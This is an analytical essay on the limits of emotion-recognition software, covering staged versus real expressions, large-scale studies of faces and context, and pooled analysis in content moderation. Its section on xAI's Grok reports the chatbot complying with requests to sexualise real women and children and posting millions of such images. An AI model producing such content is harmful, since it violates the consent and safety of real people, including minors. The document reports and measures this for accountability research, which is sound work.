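For example, one proposed expression of anger has four units: lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips. An actor who lowers the brows, tightens the lids and parts the lips uses three units, two of which match the proposed expression. The score is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3), or 0.57.

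The researchers considered a proposed expression strongly supported only if actors used it in more than 70% of the scenarios for that emotion and rarely in scenarios for other emotions. None of the 13 emotions met this standard. Fear, happiness and surprise showed moderate reliability and specificity, and the other ten did worse.

The researchers also had an algorithm group the scenarios by their emotional ratings, without telling it which emotions to look for, and chose the grouping in which the poses were most consistent. It had 80 clusters, and in 34 of them the poses were at least moderately consistent. The poses in one of the 34 resembled the textbook face for fear and those in another resembled a blend of fear and surprise, but the rest didn't resemble the standard expressions. One cluster had raised cheeks, tightened lids and pulled lip corners, which is roughly a smile, and its scenarios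 evoked happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

This last analysis is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten of the twelve most consistent clusters contained only two to four poses, and some clusters that small will look consistent by chance.

The study is better evidence about performed emotion than about felt emotion. Nobody knows what the actors felt, so it can't show how often frightened people look frightened. Most emotions don't have one standard look even when professionals act them, but fear was one of three that had a moderately standard one. Staged fear may therefore be easier than most performances to mistake for the textbook expression.

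#### Ordinary faces at home

Textbook expressions also seem to be uncommon in daily life. Katie Hoemann, Jeffrey Girard and their colleagues analysed hour-long home recordings of infants, made monthly from 6 to 17 months of age, and looked for exact matches to these expressions on the faces the infants saw. Happiness was the most common, but it appeared only 12% of the time that an infant was seeing a full face, according to KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* (2026).

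This finding is about how often the expressions occur. We can't tell from the recordings how often the adults were happy, so we can't tell whether happy adults smile. The recordings do suggest that when a recogniser scores family videos frame by frame, most of the faces will match no textbook expression. If it can only choose between emotion words and "neutral", much of the average will come from faces that fit none of the labels well. The clear matches may well be concentrated in scenes where somebody is exaggerating for the camera.

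#### The case for basic emotions

Psychologists who believe in basic emotions have a reasonable reply to much of this. They think each emotion has a typical expression, but that people depart from it when they hide their feelings or follow social rules about what to show, so they don't expect every angry person to scowl. Barrett and colleagues themselves quote Keltner and Cordaro, who reject a one-to-one match between facial movements and experiences.

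There is also evidence that faces carry some information about emotion. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes an experiment by Shvimmer and colleagues, who filmed people's faces with ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras while they watched videos. The videos were neutral or meant to elicit disgust, joy, fear or sexual arousal. Software identified which of the five types a person was watching from the recordings 43.62% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The labels came from the videos, so no observer had to guess what people felt. A study of six million online videos also found links between facial expressions and the situations in which people make them.

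The result is real, but software would have less data from a family vlog. The three cameras recorded blood flow and skin temperature, some of which the eye can't see, while YouTube provides only compressed ordinary video. Even with the extra data, the software was wrong more often than it was right.

A child who fakes fear has to copy something other people will recognise, which one could argue supports the basic-emotion view. But the child needn't be copying how frightened people look. The child could have learned the expression from emojis, films or the posters of faces that preschools use to teach children about feelings, all of which Barrett and colleagues mention.

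A loose link between faces and feelings might be good enough for pooling scores, as long as the analyst knows the detector's error rates and those rates stay the same. So for pooling, the disagreement over how stable the link is matters more than the disagreement over how strong it is. Barrett and colleagues report that how people express these six emotions varies substantially across cultures and situations, and even between people in a single situation. Going from ordinary life to performing for an audience is a very large change of situation.

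### Winks, twitches and parodies

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in his 1973 essay *Thick Description*, borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking as a secret signal to a friend. A third boy then parodies the wink by exaggerating it. A camera would record much the same movement each time, but the boys are doing different things. Ryle also has the third boy practise his parody alone in front of a mirror, and this rehearsal is a different act from the parody itself.

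The Facial Action Coding System has a unit called "wink", number 46. A coder who entered 46 for all three boys, one twitching, one winking and one parodying a wink, might be describing their eyelids correctly. But anyone who took the unit's name literally would mistake the twitch for a wink and miss the joke in the parody. Similarly, if a recogniser labels wide eyes and an open mouth "fear", anyone who takes the label literally will be wrong when the person is only acting afraid.

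If a performed emotion and a real one look exactly alike, more training data won't help a program tell them apart. Suppose that 70% of the screams with a certain appearance are staged and 30% are real. Judging from the face alone, the most accurate program would answer "staged" every time and be wrong about every real scream, or 30% of the total. In practice, staged and real screams probably differ a little, perhaps in their timing, so a good program could have a lower error rate, although convincing performers try to eliminate those differences.

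People sometimes display an emotion only because a system requires it. Northeastern Global News reports that in 2020 a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when someone smiled. The system only needed to detect smiles. But a company that pooled those smiles as a measure of morale would conclude that its staff were happy to arrive every morning, even though they had to smile to get in.

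A face can also express a role. *The dynamic mask* (Berry and Brown, 2021) used motion capture to measure how 24 professional actors moved their brows, lips and jaws while playing nine stock characters, including a king, a bully and a lover. A recogniser with only emotion labels can't label somebody as playing a bully, so it might well label them as angry. Children in family vlogs often have a role too, such as the child who always falls for tricks.

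#### Tests on posed and spontaneous faces

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) reports that the software was consistently more accurate on acted expressions than on spontaneous ones. The study tested eight products on 937 videos, some of people posing six basic emotions and others of people reacting spontaneously. The products gave the expected label in 48% to 62% of cases, less often than human viewers did.

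These products are old now, and part of the gap may come from the labels, because a researcher knows which emotion a poser is supposed to show but has to infer what a spontaneous face expresses. Still, software that does best on deliberate, textbook expressions is likely to give its highest scores to people who are acting. In pranks, a threshold of 0.9 may therefore let through a larger share of staged fear than of real fear.

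General-purpose models have since become good at this sort of test. Nelson, Winbush and colleagues (2025) showed three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, photographs of actors posing emotions. The best matched or exceeded human raters, although the models often misclassified fear. But the correct answer is the emotion the actor set out to show. Since every photograph shows acting, a model could get them all right without being able to tell acting from feeling.

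A useful test for pranks would need videos for which researchers know from another source who was in on the joke. It would score a model on whether it could identify the people who weren't. Accuracy on photographs of actors is almost no evidence of this ability, even for a much stronger model.

### When real distress is presented as a joke

The warning about pranks from Martinez Pandiani and colleagues could lead someone to ignore any fear or sadness that the software finds in a prank video. That would be the opposite error, dismissing real distress as performed, and a case from 2017 shows how serious it can be.

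A couple in Maryland ran a YouTube channel called DaddyOFive, which had more than 750,000 subscribers and featured pranks on their children. In one video, the parents put disappearing ink on a bedroom carpet, then screamed and swore at one of the boys for making the mess. He cried and insisted he hadn't done it, and eventually they told him it was a prank. When viewers objected, the parents at first defended the videos as entertainment that the family acted out or exaggerated.

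Two of the children went to live with their biological mother under an emergency custody order. In September 2017, the couple entered Alford pleas to child neglect charges, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. A court gave them five years' probation. Prosecutors cited an evaluation that found psychological harm to two of the children.

A recogniser would have been right to label the boy's crying as distress, even though the video was a prank. An analyst who mistakenly discounted the label because of the prank would probably have thought they were being careful.

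The trouble is partly with the word "staged", which can describe either an event or a reaction to it. The parents staged the ink, but the boy didn't stage his tears. Three quite different videos can carry the same title:

- Everyone is in on it, and the child is acting.
- The child doesn't know, gets a fright, and finds it funny a minute later.
- The child doesn't know, and the parents' joke is the harm.

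The fear is purely a performance only in the first case. In the second case it is real but brief, and whether it counts as distress depends on the research question. A child who starts out acting can also become upset halfway through, so there may be no single correct label for the whole video.

### How far context repairs the error

Context helps people interpret facial expressions. Barrett opens her 2022 article with a close-up of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror. The full photograph shows Serena Williams celebrating her win over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. The demonstration is slightly unfair, because Barrett tells readers that the woman is terrified before they can judge for themselves, and by her own account emotion words influence what people see. Still, few people who see the full photograph would call the expression fear.

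Le Mau and colleagues asked 842 people to rate the actors' faces alone and another 845 to rate each face together with its scenario. The two groups' ratings of the same faces did not reliably match, and the scenario contributed most of the emotional meaning.

The experiment's result supports context-aware software only when the context is true. The people in the experiment had no reason to doubt the scenarios. If a written description can outweigh a face, a title that calls a video a hilarious prank could lead viewers, annotators and models to misread a crying child as having fun. The experiment didn't test misleading descriptions, but its result makes this a reasonable worry.

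The model that Kumar and colleagues built for their dataset gives some idea of how well software currently uses context. For each five-second clip, it takes ten whole frames, the sound and text, so its input includes the room as well as the faces. The dataset also includes a description of each scene, which a video-language model wrote and annotators checked. The model learns how much weight to give each input and can, for instance, rely more on the sound when something blocks the faces.

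The model classified 63.20% of the test clips correctly as positive, negative or neutral, which is comparable to the best existing methods, according to Kumar and colleagues. However, 51% of all the clips in the dataset are positive. If the test clips have the same mix, a program that always answered "positive" would score about 51%, roughly 12 percentage points below the model.

The task is also easier than spotting a performance, because the model has to match the judgments of observers who saw the same five seconds. A prank usually takes longer than that. Kumar and colleagues cut each video into clips, so the preparation, the scream and the laughter afterwards could end up in three different clips, each with its own label. One of their sample descriptions is of a boss scolding an employee in an office, and the model scores the clip as negative with 95% confidence. The description doesn't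 indicate whether the clip comes from a real office or a comedy sketch.

More kinds of context would help with this, though some are more trustworthy than others:

| Context | What it can add | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A hospital bed, or a visible second camera | Families can stage a scene too |
| Sound | Laughter, or a child who begs someone to stop | The laughter may come from the person filming |
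| What happens next | Whether the child recovers quickly | The editor decides where the video ends |
| Title and genre | The video's presentation as a prank | The people who wrote it may want to excuse what it shows |

Genre is the easiest of these to use and also the easiest to misuse. On channel B in the earlier example, the detector flagged about 25 of 60 pranks, and about 23 of those flags were false alarms. An analyst who threw out every flag in a prank would remove all 23, along with the two or so that were right. The false positive rate in pranks would fall from 40% to zero, but sensitivity in pranks would also fall to zero, and a family could keep its videos out of the count by putting "prank" in the title.

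It is safer to use the genre to decide which error rates apply, and to have people watch some of the flagged pranks from start to finish. Even they won't always be able to tell, because the video usually doesn't show whether the child knew beforehand, how often the camera ran without anything being published, or what the child was like the next day. In the DaddyOFive case, hundreds of thousands of people subscribed to the channel, but it took an evaluation of the children to establish what the pranks had done to them.

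## What can pooling millions of videos show about emotion?

Some questions about emotion can be answered without interpreting every video correctly. A researcher who wants to know whether people make the same faces at weddings in Brazil and India, for example, would learn little from watching one wedding closely.

The study of six million online videos mentioned earlier is the most ambitious attempt to answer questions like this. Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, published it in *Nature* as "Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide". The videos came from 144 countries, which the researchers grouped into 12 regions.

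Pooling millions of videos makes it possible to cover many contexts in many regions. The first of the study's two experiments covered three million videos and 653 contexts, such as weddings, weightlifting and fireworks. If each video had one context and the videos were spread evenly, there would be about 380 for each context in each region. With only 3,000 videos, most combinations of context and region would have none. The usual alternative is a survey, but in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, Cowen and Prasad (2021) object that surveys rely heavily on local language and norms and often have small samples.

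### How the researchers compared regions

Each video needed one set of labels for expressions and another for context. For the expression labels, English-speaking raters in India made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. That is about 1.5 ratings per clip, so more than half of the clips had only one. The researchers gave the raters no training or definitions because they wanted an average person's impressions.

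A neural network then learned to predict these ratings from the face. It followed the face through the clip and used the order in which expressions appeared, which averaging over frames would lose. The raters chose from 28 categories, and the researchers kept the 16 that the network predicted best. A second network labelled the context from the video's title, description and picture.

For each region, the researchers could then correlate every expression with every context across the videos. If videos with fireworks tend to have higher scores for "awe", that pair gets a positive correlation. The 16 expressions and 653 contexts give 10,448 correlations per region.

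To compare two regions, the researchers correlated these correlations, which they call a second-order correlation. An invented example with only four pairs shows how this works:

| Expression and context | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement, practical jokes | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| Amusement, fireworks | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| Awe, practical jokes | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
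| Awe, fireworks | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.10 |

The second-order correlation is 0.68 between regions 1 and 3. It is 1 between regions 1 and 2, even though faces in region 2 are almost unrelated to context, because the method compares the pattern of the associations and ignores their overall strength.

In the real data, Cowen and colleagues found much the same pattern everywhere. Expressions that people associate with amusement were more common in videos of practical jokes, those associated with awe in videos of fireworks, and those associated with triumph in videos of sporting events. Cowen and Prasad report that regions shared 70% of the associations between expressions and contexts, and that neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones. In a further analysis, each of the 16 expressions had its own associations with contexts, rather than duplicating another's, and these held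 around the world.

The 70% is the share of associations between facial expressions and contexts that different cultures have in common. A University of California press release by Anwar wrongly describes it as the share of facial expressions they have in common. As the table shows, two regions can agree closely even when the associations in one of them are very weak. So the 70% is good evidence that the pattern is similar around the world, but it doesn't measure how much a face reveals.

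### Are the two sets of labels independent?

A network that uses the whole image to identify context might label a video "birthday party" partly because people in it are smiling, which would by itself create an association between smiles and birthday parties. To rule this out, the researchers ran a second experiment on another three million videos, in which a network assigned 1,953 contexts using only the words attached to each video. The associations were similar but slightly less consistent. Cowen told Scientific American that he had expected this, because words identify a context less accurately than video does.

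This control is good but imperfect, since the person who writes a title has usually seen the faces. It also doesn't show whether the context influenced the labels for expressions. Barrett, who wrote the commentary *Nature* published alongside the study, points out elsewhere that the raters saw a box around one face with the rest of the scene still visible.

A rater who saw fireworks behind an upturned, open-mouthed face had a good reason to choose "awe". The network receives only faces as input, but it would learn from that choice to label such faces "awe", and would then detect a lot of awe at fireworks. It would be true that people around the world make this face at fireworks, but the label "awe" would be doubtful because it came partly from the fireworks.

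### Who chose the names?

Barrett objects more broadly that all the raters came from one culture and had to choose from a list of emotion words, such as "anger", rather than descriptions, such as "scowl". The network then applied their beliefs to videos from around the world, which she calls "ethnocentrism embedded in code". Nobody could check the labels against what the people in the videos felt.

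The objection is strong against the emotion names but weaker against the pattern. Even if the raters' idea of "triumph" was peculiar to them, the network would still have found that a certain kind of face is common at sporting events in all 12 regions, whether researchers called it "triumph" or "face 11".

Comparing regions helps to expose the network's local errors, but an error it makes everywhere is more of a problem because it makes the regions look more alike. Cowen, in *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, admits that the network labelled anyone wearing sunglasses as expressing pride, and that the team threw away many of its outputs as a result. If nobody had noticed, pride would probably have seemed to be associated with beaches in every region, and that agreement would have looked like evidence of a universal human habit.

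Barrett also argues that the researchers' beliefs shaped which faces they studied. The raters looked for clips likely to contain the chosen expressions, and such a search may miss people who laugh in anger or sob with happiness. She contrasts this with a study by Srinivasan and Martinez, who used emotion words in six languages to collect more than seven million images of faces. Only 35 combinations of muscle movements turned up in the results for all six languages. They appeared in 1.87% of the images, and none was a textbook expression.

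The disagreement may come from what each team counted as the same facial expression, since both pooled millions of recordings and sample size can't explain it. Srinivasan and Martinez compared combinations of muscle movements, so two smiles that differ by one movement count as different, which makes variety easier to find. Cowen's network gives graded scores, which makes similarity easier to find because both smiles might score high on "joy".

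### Faces that people chose to publish

The researchers used mobile phone videos for the first experiment because they thought these were more likely to contain natural expressions. That seems reasonable, but somebody still decided to film each video and make it public. Barrett calls the internet "a curated version of reality".

Suppose that people smile in half of the wedding clips and half of the dinner clips on their phones. They upload every wedding clip with a smile but only half of those without one, while they upload dinner clips regardless of whether anyone smiles. Smiles will then appear in 67% of the wedding clips online and 50% of the dinner clips. This difference would still appear in a sample of millions of online videos, even though it doesn't exist among all the clips on people's phones. If people in every region choose what to upload in this way, the difference will also be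 the same in every region.

The association between amusement and practical jokes has a similar weakness. The amused faces might belong to the pranksters, bystanders or the victim, so the result can't show that children enjoy being pranked. The network is also little help with frightened children. Cowen says it was poorly suited to recognising expressions that are rarer in public data, such as disgust and fear.

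### The authors' reply and two later tests

Cowen answers the objection about feelings by saying that the study never claimed to measure them. "We don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements", he told Scientific American, adding that the same expression at sporting events might go with a better or worse experience in one culture than in another. His co-author Keltner was less cautious in the press release, saying the results supported Darwin's theory that "expressing emotion in our faces is universal among humans".

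In his later article, Cowen argues that both camps attack a position nobody holds, because everyone agrees that emotional behaviour is partly consistent and partly variable. He thinks researchers should ask which parts are consistent, and he argues that only large and varied datasets can answer this. He also says that a smile can carry information without always meaning the same thing. He is right about this, and it is the best argument for pooling, because a signal too unreliable to interpret in a single case can still be informative over many cases.

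Two later studies by Cowen and colleagues address some of the objections. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate faces from 4,659 photographs, which produced 423,193 new expressions. The participants rated the expressions in their own languages for 48 emotions and mental states. The researchers trained a network to predict these ratings while ignoring people's appearance and surroundings, and found 28 distinct dimensions. This largely answers the objections about visible scenery and about raters from a single culture. But people who copy a photograph are posing, so the study doesn't show when they would make the same face spontaneously.

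The other study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, analysed 45,231 recordings of people in North America, Europe and Japan as they watched short videos. The participants reported their own feelings, so the researchers didn't have to rely on observers. The participants' expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of experience, although individuals varied. Many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the other regions but accompanied similar feelings, so someone who pooled raw intensity across regions could mistake a difference in display for a difference in emotion.

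Both studies further support the original result. Cowen founded Hume AI, which develops emotion recognition models and employed several of the researchers in the imitation study, so it would be useful for a team with no such stake to repeat the work.

### Why a firm pattern says little about one clip

Suppose an expression appears in 30% of sampled wedding clips and 20% of sampled birthday clips. With 100 clips of each, the margin of error on the ten-point difference is about 12 points, so the true rates may be equal. With 10,000 of each, the margin is about 1.2 points, so the expression is almost certainly more common at weddings.

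Now take a single clip that shows the expression and guess where it comes from. If weddings and birthdays are equally common, 1,000 clips of each would look like this:

| | Expression | No expression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Birthdays | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 500 clips with the expression, 300 are weddings, so "wedding" is the right guess 60% of the time. With a million clips of each, the counts would be 300,000 and 200,000, and the guess would still be right 60% of the time. More data makes the analyst more certain of the two percentages but doesn't move them further apart.

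If the analyst also guesses "birthday" whenever the expression is missing, they will label 1,100 of the 2,000 clips correctly, or 55%, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

Guessing the context from an expression is much less reliable when the context is rare. If weddings make up 1% of clips and the expression appears in 20% of all the others, only 1.5% of the clips that show it are weddings. With hundreds of possible contexts, most will be about as rare as weddings, or rarer. This guess is also only about the situation, which is easier to establish than what somebody felt in it.

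Pooling can still help with a single case if the analyst has many recordings of it. If 100 independent clips all come from weddings or all come from birthdays, an analyst who guesses "wedding" whenever at least 25 show the expression would be right about 88% of the time. Clips from one family aren't independent, though, because the same few people appear in most of them, so 100 of them would provide less information than 100 independent clips.

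### Twenty-seven married couples

In December 2026, news sites reported on research that seemed to draw conclusions about individual marriages from people's faces, with headlines such as StudyFinds' *AI Facial Tracking Could Help Spot Troubled Marriages, Study Finds* (2026). For the study, *Characterizing multidimensional facial synchrony for relationship quality detection*, Fora, Miville and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings of couples made between 2015 and 2017.

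Each couple had two ten-minute conversations in a laboratory. Of about 150 couples, the researchers kept the 27 for whom the software had tracked both faces at the same time for at least 60 seconds, and they analysed one minute from each couple. Each spouse had also filled in a six-question survey about their marriage, scored out of 45.

The software measured 20 facial movements 25 times a second. For each movement, the researchers multiplied the husband's value by the wife's in every frame and added up the products over overlapping windows of up to 40 seconds. A program then grouped couples with similar results into two clusters, without using the survey.

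The researchers call their measure synchrony, but their formula also gives higher values when both faces are very expressive. If both spouses hold a steady smile at an intensity of 50, each frame adds 2,500 to the total. If their smiles instead switch between 0 and 10 in perfect time, the average frame adds only 50.

The main result is a silhouette score of 0.80, compared with 0.46 for a method that used averages and other summary statistics. This score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how cleanly the clusters separate, not whether they match happy and unhappy marriages. When Fora and colleagues lengthened the windows from 8 to 40 seconds, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.80, but the numbers of correctly and incorrectly placed couples didn't change.

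The line between happy and unhappy is also questionable. The researchers set it at a combined survey score of 80 out of 90, partly by looking at how the couples clustered, and didn't test it on new couples. Spouses who scored 39 and 40 out of 45 would total 79 and count as "Distressed/At-Risk". The researchers say the threshold suits this sample and isn't a clinical cutoff.

By this definition, 14 couples were unhappy and 13 were happy. Prada (2026), in *Researchers Use AI Facial Tracking To Spot Unhappy Marriages*, reports that the software at one point grouped half of the happy couples with the unhappy ones. That would be six or seven happy couples. Even if the software grouped all 14 unhappy couples correctly, about a third of the couples in the unhappy group would be happy. At the same error rates, among 100 couples of whom 20 were unhappy, it would correctly flag all 20 and wrongly flag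 40 happy couples.

*The Dance of Smiles* (2024) also found a difference between groups, with couples who weren't distressed synchronising their smiles more than couples seeking therapy. Happier couples' faces probably do differ somewhat on average, but 27 couples are too few to estimate by how much. Prada also writes that the researchers found a flexible rhythm in the happiest couples, who knew when to share a feeling and when to ease off. But in the paper, this is an interpretation based on a theory about healthy relationships.

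The result is of very little use for judging any one couple, and Fora and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. They hope such software might one day detect trouble before couples report it. So far, they have compared it only with couples' survey answers, so asking a couple the six questions is a better way to find out whether they are happy.

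## How does case-by-case review hide patterns of harmful content?

The marriage study was an attempt to judge individual couples from a pattern in pooled recordings. Content reviewers can make the opposite mistake, judging each video sensibly but missing a pattern because nobody looks at the videos together.

### Two flags on one channel, sixty on thirty

Suppose a nudity detector normally flags one family video in 200. A reviewer looks at a channel with 200 videos and finds two flags, twice the usual number. About 26% of channels this size would get two or more flags by chance alone, so the reviewer has no reason to suspect anything unusual.

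Now suppose that 30 channels each have 200 videos and two flags. At the usual rate, the 6,000 videos would have 30 flags, but they have 60. The probability of getting 60 or more by chance is about one in a million. All 30 reviewers were right to move on, but something has probably doubled the rate.

The rate is double the usual one in every row of this table, and only the number of channels changes:

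| Channels | Flags expected | Flags found | Probability of at least this many by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 26% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 5% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.0001% |

The probability falls so fast because random variation grows only with the square root of the expected count. As the expected count rises from one flag to 30, the excess also rises from one to 30, but random variation typically rises from about one flag to about five and a half.

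Asking reviewers to be more alert doesn't solve the problem. If they raised an alarm at two flags, about eight of 30 ordinary channels would trigger one. Waiting for five flags would make false alarms rare, but a channel whose rate had doubled would reach five only about 5% of the time. Among 30 such channels, one or two would typically trigger an alarm, and about a fifth of the time none would.

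An analyst also needs to look at how flags are spread across channels, because the total alone can mislead. Sixty flags across 30 channels could mean two on each, which suggests a shared cause, such as a fashion for bath-time videos. The same total could mean 31 on one channel and one on each of the others, which suggests a problem with that family.

### Home videos that were harmless one by one

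In the invented example, each flag marks a video that somebody might worry about, but in 2019 Jonas Kaiser, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Yasodara Córdova found a pattern on YouTube made up of videos that a reviewer would have had no reason to flag.

Researchers studying YouTube's influence in Brazil had a server follow the site's recommendations thousands of times and mapped where they led, according to Gizmodo. The New York Times, quoted by Boing Boing, reported that the recommendation system had grouped innocent home videos of children and was often suggesting them to people who had been watching sexual content. The families didn't know. "It's YouTube's algorithm that connects these channels", said Kaiser, one of the researchers.

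A reviewer would rightly have cleared any one of these home videos. The harm came from which videos the system placed beside it and which people the system showed it to, and a reviewer can't see either by watching the video. Deleting the videos would have penalised the families for something YouTube's software did. *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* (Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, 2019) recounts that YouTube made changes after the researchers shared their findings with the Times, and that US lawmakers demanded consequences.

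However, the researchers' map came from a server rather than from viewers, so it is good evidence of where the recommendations led but can't show how many people followed the recommendations.

Evaluations of AI systems often have a similar gap. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking whether AI systems meet ethical principles. Of these, 57% assess the model, 43% assess its output, and only 25% assess how users interact with the output, with some measures falling into more than one group. They point out that harm can arise from how parts of a system interact even when each part works as intended. This can happen when a harmless video is combined with a recommender that keeps people watching.

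### Three million images from one chatbot

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that alters photos at users' request and posts the results publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had generated. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users were asking it to undress women and children in real photos.

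People could see that many of these images were harmful without pooling anything. But no number of single complaints could show how much of Grok's output was like this. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, estimated it from a sample:

1. It drew 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January.
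2. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini assessed each image for photorealism, sexualised content and the apparent age of the people in it, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026).
3. People checked all the images of children by hand.
4. CCDH multiplied the shares in the sample by the total number of images.

An image counted as sexualised if it was a photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. Of the images, 12,995 (65%) were sexualised, and 101 were sexualised pictures of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats the totals CCDH calculated from these counts: 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 sexualised images of children.

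Those totals are less precise than they look. Sampling error is only about 30,000 either way for the three million, but the figure for children is based on just 101 images, so a reasonable range for it is about 19,000 to 28,000.

The classifier adds much more uncertainty than sampling does. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95%. If the mistakes were all false alarms, the true share would be about 59%, and if they were all missed cases, about 72%. That is a range of 2.7 to 3.3 million images, about ten times as wide as the range from sampling, but the total is in the millions either way.

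The three million figure has a more serious limit. CCDH didn't look at the requests, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes, so it couldn't separate altered photos of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. A picture like Musk's would also count. The headline of MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) therefore claims more than the evidence supports, since "deepfake" usually implies a real person.

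#### Four counts of the same chatbot's images

Other teams counted different things. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 images and another to classify whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) looked for people in "minimal attire". *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied.

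| Counted by | Period | Units | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised people | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised women | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3% |

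All four figures could be right. The last is probably so much lower because its definition is narrower and X had restricted Grok by then, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

X and xAI did not answer the Times's request for comment. X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 January (Engadget gives the 9th). The following week, it barred requests to Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app or website. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X.

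AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images with people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. It is unlikely that so many users independently lost interest within two weeks, so the drop is fairly good evidence that the company's choices made a large difference. But the restriction to paying users also changed who could request images, so the drop doesn't show how much Grok's own safeguards improved.

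### Accounts that look normal on their own

Researchers who study fake accounts encountered the same problem years earlier. Studying accounts one at a time can hide the fact that they are working together, according to the survey *Beyond Disinformation* (2026).

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes nearly a thousand automated Twitter accounts that a marketing firm operated for a Rome mayoral candidate. Each had a stolen photo, a believable biography and thousands of followers, and posted a few tweets a day, often quotes or songs. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted him within minutes.

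The researchers recruited 247 Twitter users to judge accounts one at a time, with at least three people judging each account. The majority verdict was right for 91% of older, cruder bots and 92% of genuine accounts, but for only 24% of bots like the candidate's. Twitter did no better with these newer bots, as between 95% and 99.6% of the accounts in three groups of them were still online, about the same share as for genuine users.

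One method that worked, "digital DNA", turns each account's actions into a string of letters, such as T for a tweet and R for a retweet, then searches for accounts that share a suspiciously long stretch. On an equal mix of genuine accounts and the candidate's bots, it caught 97% of the bots, and 98% of the accounts it flagged were bots. BotOrNot?, a service that scored accounts individually, caught 21% of the bots.

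The advantage wasn't universal. On a mix that included accounts advertising Amazon products, BotOrNot? caught 95% of the bots and digital DNA caught 86%, although more than a third of the accounts BotOrNot? flagged weren't bots. The researchers had also identified the bots by comparing accounts with one another, which favors detectors that do the same.

Only about half of the accounts that retweeted the candidate were bots. Many of the others were presumably supporters. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and memes also align people's behaviour without anyone planning it. So a group-level method needs to estimate how much similarity to expect from people acting independently.

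#### How much similarity to expect by chance

*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that measures how similar two accounts are in the hashtags, links and retweets they share, giving more weight to rare items. The program then simulates pairs of accounts that are as active as the real ones but pick items at random, with popular items picked more often, and counts how many simulated pairs are at least as similar as the real pair.

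In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. For the less active pair, this was suspicious because fewer than 1% of simulated pairs were as similar. For the busier pair, more than 90% were, because two people who use hundreds of popular hashtags will share many of them anyway.

Silva and colleagues tested this on nine known operations, in datasets with about 152,000 accounts. On average, the best version ranked a random account from an operation above a random ordinary one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It scored 97% on the Cuban operation but 34% on one of the Iranian ones, which is worse than chance. Only about half of the operations' accounts were active enough to be included. Given these limits, it would be unwise to suspend anyone on this evidence alone.

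Many older methods of detecting coordination look for tight clusters of accounts. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, explain that these methods find clusters even when everyone acts independently. In their tests on 26 operations, a cluster's density was of little use in determining whether it was the real operation. They also cite a reanalysis of claims that different states had coordinated their campaigns. The statistical evidence for those claims disappeared once researchers added ordinary accounts for comparison.

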